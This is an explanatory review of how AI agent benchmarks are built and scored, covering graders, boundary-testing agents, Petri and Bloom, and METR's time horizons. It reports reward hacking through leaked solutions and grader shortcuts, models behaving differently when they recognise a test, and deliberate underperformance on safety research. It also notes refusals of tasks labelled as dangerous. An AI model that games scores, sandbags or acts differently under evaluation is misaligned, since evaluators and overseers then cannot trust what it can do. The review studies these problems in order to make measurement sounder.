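Reward hacking means getting a high score without using the intended ability. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for it in 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to check each record for whether the test left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that comes across a hidden answer and ignores it has not inflated its score, but a faulty grader can give full marks to a worthless submission even if the agent didn't try to cheat.

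HackDetect is fairly reliable. On 53 records that people had also labelled, 29 of its 31 positive findings were right, but it missed nine of the 38 real cases.

The results varied widely between sets. On Frontier Science, a set of science problems, HackDetect found misleading scores in 331 of 494 records, mostly because agents had found a published solution instead of deriving one. The rate was similar on AutoLab, a test of research tasks, though from only 36 records. It was at most 21.7% on every other set, and several had no cases. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because Shao and colleagues chose five of the sets for looking suspicious.

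The 494 Frontier Science records are the successful attempts out of 960, so about a third of all attempts involved a misleading score. If none of those would have succeeded legitimately, the true success rate was 17% rather than 51%. Some probably would have, so 17% is a lower limit for this sample.

Shao and colleagues could compare the score with and without the shortcut in five cases. The difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how bad the problem can get, but they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

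Much of what the agents did would be sensible at work. An accountant who finds an official worked example that matches her client's case should use it, and so should an agent. Using the example becomes a fault when the score is meant to measure whether the agent could work out the answer itself.

### Pass/fail and graded credit

Most agent tests record only whether an attempt passed or failed, which loses information even when the verdict is right. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that this is why many benchmarks seem saturated. For example, contest scores on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted an attempt as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, although nearly half of all attempts had beaten that contestant.

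Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. With the contest winner's result as the pass mark, the newest models separated again, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a score that keeps rising above the human level. If J is the quantity that matters, such as speed, then

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)))

Here G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 otherwise, J₀ is the starting level and J₁ is the level of an expert's solution. If an expert makes a program four times as fast, an agent that doubles the program's speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. A fast program that gives wrong results scores 0. The cap of 3 stops one very high result from dominating the average.

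Pass/fail scoring can hide large differences. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests already measured some quantity and then discarded it. On one task, three of the models passed on every attempt. One of them, Claude Opus 5, typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast.

This remedy, graded credit, applies to a minority of tasks. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity in this way, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench, where an outcome such as a refund is either correct or not. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scores already separated the leading models, graded credit blurred the differences between them.

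Many other tasks have a list of requirements, and a grader can give credit for each one. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four models completed between 1.0% and 3.8% of tasks perfectly, which makes them look similarly weak. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one is clearly ahead. The benchmark caps the score of any attempt that lacks an essential feature, and gives zero if the agent breaks the existing software. Failed attempts often contain a lot of correct work. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), failed attempts passed 52–66% of the individual checks on average.

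Strict grading also has a good argument behind it. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior engineering work, fails an attempt that makes one important unsupported claim, because a colleague who found such a claim would doubt the rest of the report. The strict score matters more when nobody will check the work, while partial credit is more useful to a developer comparing two weak models or an accountant who will finish the agent's draft.

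### The validity of graders

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent tests. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and seven had graders whose results didn't reliably reflect success. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o, because the right response to many of the requests was to leave the booking unchanged.

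In Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, these faults appear as one part of a longer chain. Caban divides an agent test into its tasks, its simulated users and its grader, and proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the three:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the tasks retain 70% of what the test should measure, the simulation 80% and the grader 75%, at most 42% remains. This is only a rule of thumb, as Caban says. Nobody knows how to measure these percentages on a common scale, and a fault in one part may offset a fault in another instead of adding to it.

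The evidence Caban collects on each part is more useful than the formula. In one study with real people from four countries, agents' success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real customers, simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

When a person or a language model does the grading, a second grader should usually reach the same verdict. The simple agreement rate is misleading because graders also agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban looked at 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion across the field could differ. A fixed program always gives the same verdict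 on the same answer, but it can be consistently wrong, as the Django password test shows.

Even with a good grader, it can be unclear what a benchmark score means. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) studied nine coding benchmarks that appear in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Eight had enough documentation to analyse what they measured. Of these, only two explicitly stated which ability they were measuring, and six used a single measure of success. Writing code that passes tests is one part of a programmer's job, and it provides little evidence of the ability to design a system or review someone else's work. Berndt and colleagues point to gaps in the evidence but don't claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Of the three reports, only the one for Claude Opus 5.5 still includes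 SWE-Bench Pro.

### Which way the faults push

Suppose an agent really solves a share t of the tasks. The grader rejects a share a of its correct solutions and accepts a share b of its wrong ones. Its score is then

score = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b

If the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 40% of wrong ones, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks also scores 80%, because the two errors cancel out. An agent that solves 70% scores 75%. The real difference between the agents is 10 points, twice the measured one, although both scores look plausible. In general, a grader that rejects a fraction a of correct solutions and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones multiplies every difference between agents by 1 − a − b.

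As long as that number is positive, faults that affect all agents equally can shrink a lead but can't reverse it. To change the order, they have to affect some agents more than others, as when one model has seen the answers and another hasn't. The main faults can be sorted as follows:

| Fault | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details | Depresses scores | 82 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified |
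| The environment has changed since release | Depresses scores | 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld |
| Tight limits on cost or turns | Depresses scores, may reorder models | GPT-5 at 23.3% rather than 41.8% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Tests miss errors | Inflates scores | One in five successful patches on SWE-bench Verified |
| Doing nothing counts as success | Inflates scores | 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
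| Answers are within reach or memorised | Inflates scores, may reorder models | Two thirds of successful attempts on Frontier Science |
| Pass mark is too low | Hides differences | Top ten tied on ALE-Bench |

Zhu and colleagues report that changes to websites lowered one agent's score on OSWorld's browser tasks by 28 points. The changes affected 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28%, so this is the largest drop they could have caused, and it is possible only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

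Researchers disagree about how much lax tests affect agents' rankings. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests and reported a significant reshuffling of the leaderboard, with the top agent dropping to fifth place. On a newer version of the same leaderboard, Dong and colleagues found that correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents, but so did deleting the same share of each agent's successes at random. The top agents' scores were so close that almost any change to the results would have reordered them.

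Dong and colleagues have the better explanation for the changes in rank between neighbours. SWE-bench Verified can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, and no two neighbours in the top ten were more than 1.4 points apart. But the share of successful patches that failed the stronger tests varied from 10.8% to 23.2% between agents, which is more than chance would produce. Lax tests can therefore distort a comparison between two particular agents, even if most of the changes in rank are noise.

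Replacing a whole benchmark can matter more. When Artificial Analysis swapped SWE-Bench Pro for DeepSWE, a test with newly written tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's combined coding index, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

### Checks for a sound agent test

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a test's tasks, its grader and the way its builders report results. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, it removed faults that had inflated scores by 33 percentage points. Together with the later audits, it suggests these checks:

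1. **Run a known solution.** It should pass every time. Deng and colleagues ran their tests three times and removed any that gave inconsistent results.
2. **Run an agent that does nothing.** If it scores well, the builders should change the tasks or at least publish its score beside the others.
3. **Attack the grader from both sides.** It should reject wrong solutions that look right and accept correct ones that differ from the reference.
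4. **Show the task to an expert who sees only what the agent sees.** The expert can point out anything that the grader requires but the instructions leave out.
5. **Keep the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach.** *OWE-Bench* (2026), for example, passes only the finished work to a separate, offline grader, which tries it on cases that the agent has never seen.
6. **Read records of successes as well as failures.** A pass on a task that seems impossible deserves particular attention.
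7. **Compare the grader with people.** Where a language model gives the marks, the builders should report how often it agrees with experts, corrected for chance.
8. **Publish the conditions and the margin of error.** The conditions include the harness, the limits on cost and turns, and any faults that the builders know about. Models that the test can't separate should share a rank.
9. **Give some of the passing work to the people who would have to use it.** The maintainers in METR's study found problems that no test in the benchmark was looking for.

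## Using AI agents to find the limits of a model

A fixed list of tasks can locate a model's limit only if its builders guessed roughly where that limit would be. A score of 2% or 98% shows that the list is too hard or too easy for the model, but not by how much. The guesses also go out of date quickly, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. A boundary-testing agent is an AI system that searches for the point where another model, the target, begins to fail, choosing each new task based on how the target did on earlier ones.

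### The search loop

The agent repeats five steps:

1. **Propose a task.** The agent writes the instructions, prepares any materials and decides how to grade the result.
2. **Check that the task is solvable.** Nobody can learn anything from a model's failure at an impossible task. The best check is a working solution. Failing that, another agent can look for faults, as OpenAI's agents did on SWE-Bench Pro.
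3. **Run the target several times.** One attempt can't distinguish a task that the target never completes from one that it completes half the time.
4. **Grade the attempts.**
5. **Choose the next task.** It should be harder if the target nearly always succeeds and easier if it nearly always fails. Once the limit on one kind of task is clear, the agent tries a different kind.

The invented tax form is convenient for this, because a program can produce a form of any length along with its correct answer. Suppose the agent is looking for the length at which a model completes half of the forms. It starts by giving the model five forms of eight lines each. After four or five successes, it doubles the length. After one or none, it tries a length halfway between the current one and the last one the model could handle. After two or three, it gives the model 20 more forms of the same length.

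| Round | Lines per form | Forms completed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 of 5 | Double the length |
| 2 | 16 | 5 of 5 | Double the length |
| 3 | 32 | 4 of 5 | Double the length |
| 4 | 64 | 0 of 5 | Go halfway back, to 48 |
| 5 | 48 | 2 of 5 | Give 20 more forms |
| 6 | 48 | 9 of 20 | Stop |

The model completed 11 of 25 forms with 48 lines, or 44%, so its limit is probably a little below that length. The agent used 45 forms, more than half of them close to the limit. A fixed test that spread 45 forms evenly over nine lengths would have only five at 48 lines. Even with 25, the model's true success rate at that length could be from about 27% to 63%.

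Small samples can also mislead the agent during the search. If a model correctly completes half of the forms of a given length on average, it will still get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, and the agent will then move on to longer forms. A careful agent later retests lengths it has already moved past.

A simple program could follow these rules without AI. An agent is worth its cost when it changes the kind of task. For example, if it found a limit near 48 lines, it could switch to the flat version of the form to see whether the chain of steps caused the limit.

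An agent that tests more tasks will also record more false weaknesses. Suppose the target model completes each of 1,000 tasks 80% of the time, and the agent records a weakness whenever three attempts at a task all fail. About eight tasks will fail all three attempts by chance (0.2³ × 1,000). Repeating the test on new versions of those eight tasks would show that nearly all of the recorded weaknesses were false.

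Tasks found this way are also unfair for ranking models. If two equally good models each fail a random 10% of tasks, a test made up of the first model's failures gives that model 0% and the other about 90%.

### Automated capability discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces a general version of this loop. One model, the "scientist", writes groups of related tasks as code, and another, the "subject", attempts them. The scientist begins with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round it receives a random sample from the archive and proposes a new task. It then checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the subject solves it. It discards proposals that are too similar to tasks already in the archive. Code grades the tasks that have a single right answer,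 and GPT-4o grades the rest.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks, at about ten cents each. They ranged from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did only the first two. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the run, so the search was far from complete, unless the novelty filter was too lenient.

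People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks were unclear or invalid. The reviewers checked whether the instructions matched the task's description and the ability it was meant to test, so a task could pass without having a solution.

One of the paper's own examples seems to be a case of this. GPT-4o has to describe a solid object from three views. In the front view, a triangle three units high sits on a square four units high, so the object must be seven units tall. The side view is only five units tall, including the triangle, so no object fits both views. GPT-4o replied that the object was a pyramid with a height of three units and a total height of five, which makes no sense either. The paper presents this answer as a surprising success.

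The reviewers also marked the subject's answers, and Lu and colleagues compared these marks with the automatic ones. They report an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the grader and the reviewers passed exactly the same answers. For every 100 answers that both passed, they disagreed on about 33 others. The grader was too lenient more often than too strict. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated very difficult, which is a serious drawback when looking for a model's limits.

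With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and the same subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks. They covered many of the same topics as the earlier tasks but included stranger ones, such as inventing a language for underwater creatures that navigate by echo. The scientist can also adapt to a weaker subject. In a new search with the small model Llama 3 8B as the subject, GPT-4o found a logic puzzle on which Llama repeated the same deductions about a Norwegian and a Swede until it ran out of tokens.

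All of these tasks were single exchanges of text, and the models date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent could find the limits of a current model on a day's work. A valid task may also be useless. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

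### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has built two tools that use similar methods to study behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. One of them, Petri, is for exploring a target model's behaviour. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed, and an "auditor" model works out the details. The auditor plays the user, simulates any tools and talks to the target over many turns. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

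Anthropic piloted Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 built-in seeds and is a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows a behaviour that researchers have already specified. It works in four stages. An agent studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and acts out each scenario with the target model. A judge then scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

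One of the behaviours is self-preferential bias. The target picks the best of several similar items, such as summaries of a research paper, one of which is labelled as the target's own work. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test of this bias.

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model shows a given behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models that had secret instructions to act in ten odd ways, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

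They also marked 40 transcripts by hand. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This figure may be slightly inflated, because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and one other model.

The results depend heavily on which model does the testing. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the secretly cheerful model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher with the other testers. How long the tester reasoned also affected which of the four Claude models looked most biased. Gupta and colleagues measured how far the rankings agreed across four levels of reasoning and got 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level of agreement that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out as the least biased in nearly every set-up, so that finding is more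 secure than the order of the other three.

Anyone who relies on an AI agent to test a model needs to know how much the agent misses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that direct questions don't reveal, and an auditing agent has to find them. A similar check for an agent that tests the limits of a model's abilities would be to give it several models with known weaknesses and count how many of those weaknesses it finds.

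### What a tester can miss

An agent testing a model may fail to recognise a correct answer that is beyond its own ability, or may accept a wrong one that looks impressive. If the agent is weaker than the model, its search can find the agent's limits instead of the model's.

This matters less for problems that are easy to set and check but hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, so an agent can ask for the factors of the result even if it could never factorise that number itself. Similarly, the program that makes the invented tax form also calculates the answer. There is no similarly easy way to check a doctor's treatment plan, and an agent that can't write a good plan may not recognise one.

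The tester may also have the same blind spots as the target. If GPT-4o writes the tasks, attempts them and grades the answers, a mistake about tax law could pass through all three stages undetected. One remedy is to use models from several developers. *Petri*, an online reference page, describes an audit of Claude Mythos Preview with 362 seeds, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors. Three models, each from a different developer, scored every transcript, and the final result was the average of their scores.

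Using scorers from different developers helps, but these models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Averaging their scores can also hide a useful disagreement. If one scorer detects a serious problem and rates it 9 out of 10, while the other two miss it and give 2, the average is an unremarkable 4.3.

Finally, an agent that has to produce thousands of tasks with automatic grading will tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. It may write many puzzles and few requests for advice to a worried client, and the limit it finds would then be a limit on solving puzzles. Using a model as judge allows a wider range of tasks. But an agent looking for the limits of ability needs to check whether code works and whether the agent being tested really finished a job, and Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for those checks.

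### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make any measured limit unreliable because the model may behave differently in ordinary use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in 1–2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for an experimental model.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The pseudonymous cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better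 or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for test awareness.

METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026) used investigator agents to explore 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. METR reports that fake environments and honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave) often helped recent models tell the two kinds of test apart. This doesn't show that the models can tell a test from real work, since both kinds of test may look artificial.

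How a model interprets a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognizes the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to impress their testers. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

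Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Agents succeeded substantially more often when told the test's real objective, and less often when told a false one. The improvement is not very surprising, because the real objective is also a hint about what to do. The decline is more important for measuring a model's limits. On a tax form with a missing figure, a model that thinks the aim is to finish every form may make up a number, even though it can notice the gap.

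An informal experiment from the same month seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Claude models a coding task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely changed the share for Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

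But that sentence also hints at what the test measures, so this may be another case of a stated objective changing behaviour. The result comes from a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the grader on a separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 task without the added sentence.

More realistic tests should make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its simulated situations more convincing, and Google DeepMind has placed honeypots in code that its researchers use. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) found low rates of evaluation awareness, which usually came from the instructions and not the surroundings. *AutoHoney*, also from Google DeepMind, generates such tests automatically. Its results include cases where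 a model recognised a test and misbehaved anyway, so awareness doesn't always make a result too favourable.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbags, an agent testing its limits will find a limit lower than the real one, and repeating the search won't help. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, whereas a success does show that it can, provided the grader is sound and no shortcut was available.

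Refusals can similarly distort estimates of a model's limits. METR planted false labels in some of the tasks it gave to GPT-5. According to METR's report, as quoted in an online post by Ivanov, GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task labeled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. The model rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Counting these refusals as failures would understate GPT-5's ability at those tasks, so testers should report refusals separately.

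Evidence of hidden underperformance is harder to interpret. One of the ten odd behaviours in the Bloom study was deliberately doing poor work on AI safety research. Bloom's report on an ordinary Claude model from 2025 put the rate at 14% of scenarios, or seven of 50 conversations, mostly as subtle losses of quality. But a judge that can't reliably tell whether code works will also struggle to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, so some of the seven may just be bad code.

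A score far below chance can be a sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses blindly gets about 50 right, and it gets 30 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A model that scores 30 either recognises some of the right answers and avoids them, or has a misconception that the question writers expected. Testers can tell these apart by asking the model to explain its answers or by rewriting the wrong options. A score near 50 is less informative, because a model could get it by guessing or by underperforming on purpose.

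A more general check is to keep the task the same and change what the model is told about the consequences. Suppose the model in the worked example completes 11 of 25 forms when told that a high score will delay its release, and 20 of 25 when told that the test is a practice run. A gap that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons. The forms are equally difficult in both cases, so the lower score is probably not the model's limit. The agent should continue its search with longer forms, using the practice-run instructions.

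## Common scales for many tests: human task time and composite indices

A model might reach 48 lines on the invented tax form, 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 44% on OSWorld 2.0. Each result has its own unit, so nobody can sensibly average them or say which is the most impressive. Researchers have tried two ways of putting different tests on a common scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and so expresses a model's ability in minutes or hours. Composite indices combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one ability score with no natural unit.

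### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR works out a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

1. **Time skilled people on each task.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 9, for example, the length is √(4 × 9), or 6 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
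2. **Run the model.** The agent attempts each task six times, and a program grades the results. Language models and people then search the records for reward hacking, and METR rescores runs where necessary.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. **Read off the horizon.** This is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

METR uses a logistic curve, which one can write as

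P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon of 27 hours may sound like a model that can be trusted with a day's work. But if b is 0.6, the model completes 88% of one-hour tasks and only 67% of eight-hour tasks. To find its 80% horizon, set P(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

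t = h × 0.25^(1/b) = 27 × 0.25^(1/0.6) ≈ 2.7 hours

The 80% horizon is therefore a tenth of the headline figure.

Real slopes are about this size. The slope b equals ln(4) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. According to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's first estimates of these horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which gives a slope of 0.81. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, which gives 0.53. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting the following month, so the second slope is less certain.

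The slope matters even more at higher success rates. With a 27-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 46 seconds if b is 0.6, and between five and six minutes if b is 0.81. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate across tasks of about that length, and its rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

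The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is also often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task from the two-hour group may take an agent much less than two hours. Joining short tasks together also does not make a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one at the same time.

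### A changing set of tasks

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a larger set of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. It then measured some of the same models again (95% intervals in brackets):

| | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
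|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

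When METR recalculated its time horizons with new tasks and new testing software, GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times GPT-4's to 59 times, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and the new software made little difference. The recalculated trend since 2019 was still a doubling about every seven months, but METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models in that calculation.

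The new tasks soon became too easy as well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the number literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and the human times for many of the long tasks were guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

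*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart but have substantially overlapping intervals. This is a fair objection to the estimates of how long each model's horizon is, but a weaker one to conclusions about which model is better. METR's intervals account for how much the result might have changed with a completely different set of tasks, but both models attempted largely the same tasks. An unusually hard set would have lowered both horizons, so comparing the models task by task would reveal a difference that the overlapping intervals hide.

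### The November 2026 update

METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

times a year. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about 3.3 times a year. METR also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them.

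Some news reports slightly overstate this. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. The success rate at that length is only 50%.

Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In the January set, METR lacked valid timings for 29% of tasks. The main reason is presumably cost. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, or $960,000 at $300 an hour, and anyone who failed would have to be replaced.

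The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, where models did worse. In one, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the results useful. Yet Newsroom America and Faisal report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on this task that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

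These two statements are compatible if the bar is a competent design and METR needs something better for its research. They are hard to reconcile if the bar is usefulness, and neither article defines the bar. Either way, models have improved a lot at this kind of work in a year, but METR's researchers would still have to design their own evaluations.

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work that OpenAI employees give to the company's models.

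METR has too few judgement tasks to calculate a trend for them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The tenfold yearly increase therefore applies to work with checkable answers, and nobody yet has a comparable figure for other work.

### Errors in the human times

METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the main pieces of evidence in arguments about the future of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics have therefore examined the chart's method in detail.

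METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The intervals became 14% wider, a modest change.

The larger risk is an error in the same direction on every task. People differ a good deal in how long they take to do the same work. If METR's timings were all too short or too long by that much, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon of 27 hours could actually be 12 hours or 62. The factor of 2.3 is the effect of one assumed error, not the margin of error on METR's figures.

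Such an error barely affects the growth rate. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

The doubling time would change more if the error grew with task length. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling four times, or once every four months. If METR happened to give its hardest tasks to unusually fast people, an ordinary professional might need 32 hours for the tasks labelled as 16 hours. The horizon would then have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

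Another source of error is that METR averages only the times of successful attempts. Someone who gave up after ten hours would probably have needed longer than the people who finished in six. Taking failures into account lengthens the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28–47%.

METR thinks its task times are probably longer than experts need in their everyday work. The people it pays come to each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer. An accountant who has prepared a client's return for ten years may need one hour for work that takes a newcomer four. A model with a four-hour horizon would then succeed about half the time on tasks that take her an hour.

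### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's method also assumes that making a task ten times longer always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* using item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items. In that model, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty.

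METR's curve has nearly the same form, as one can see by rearranging it:

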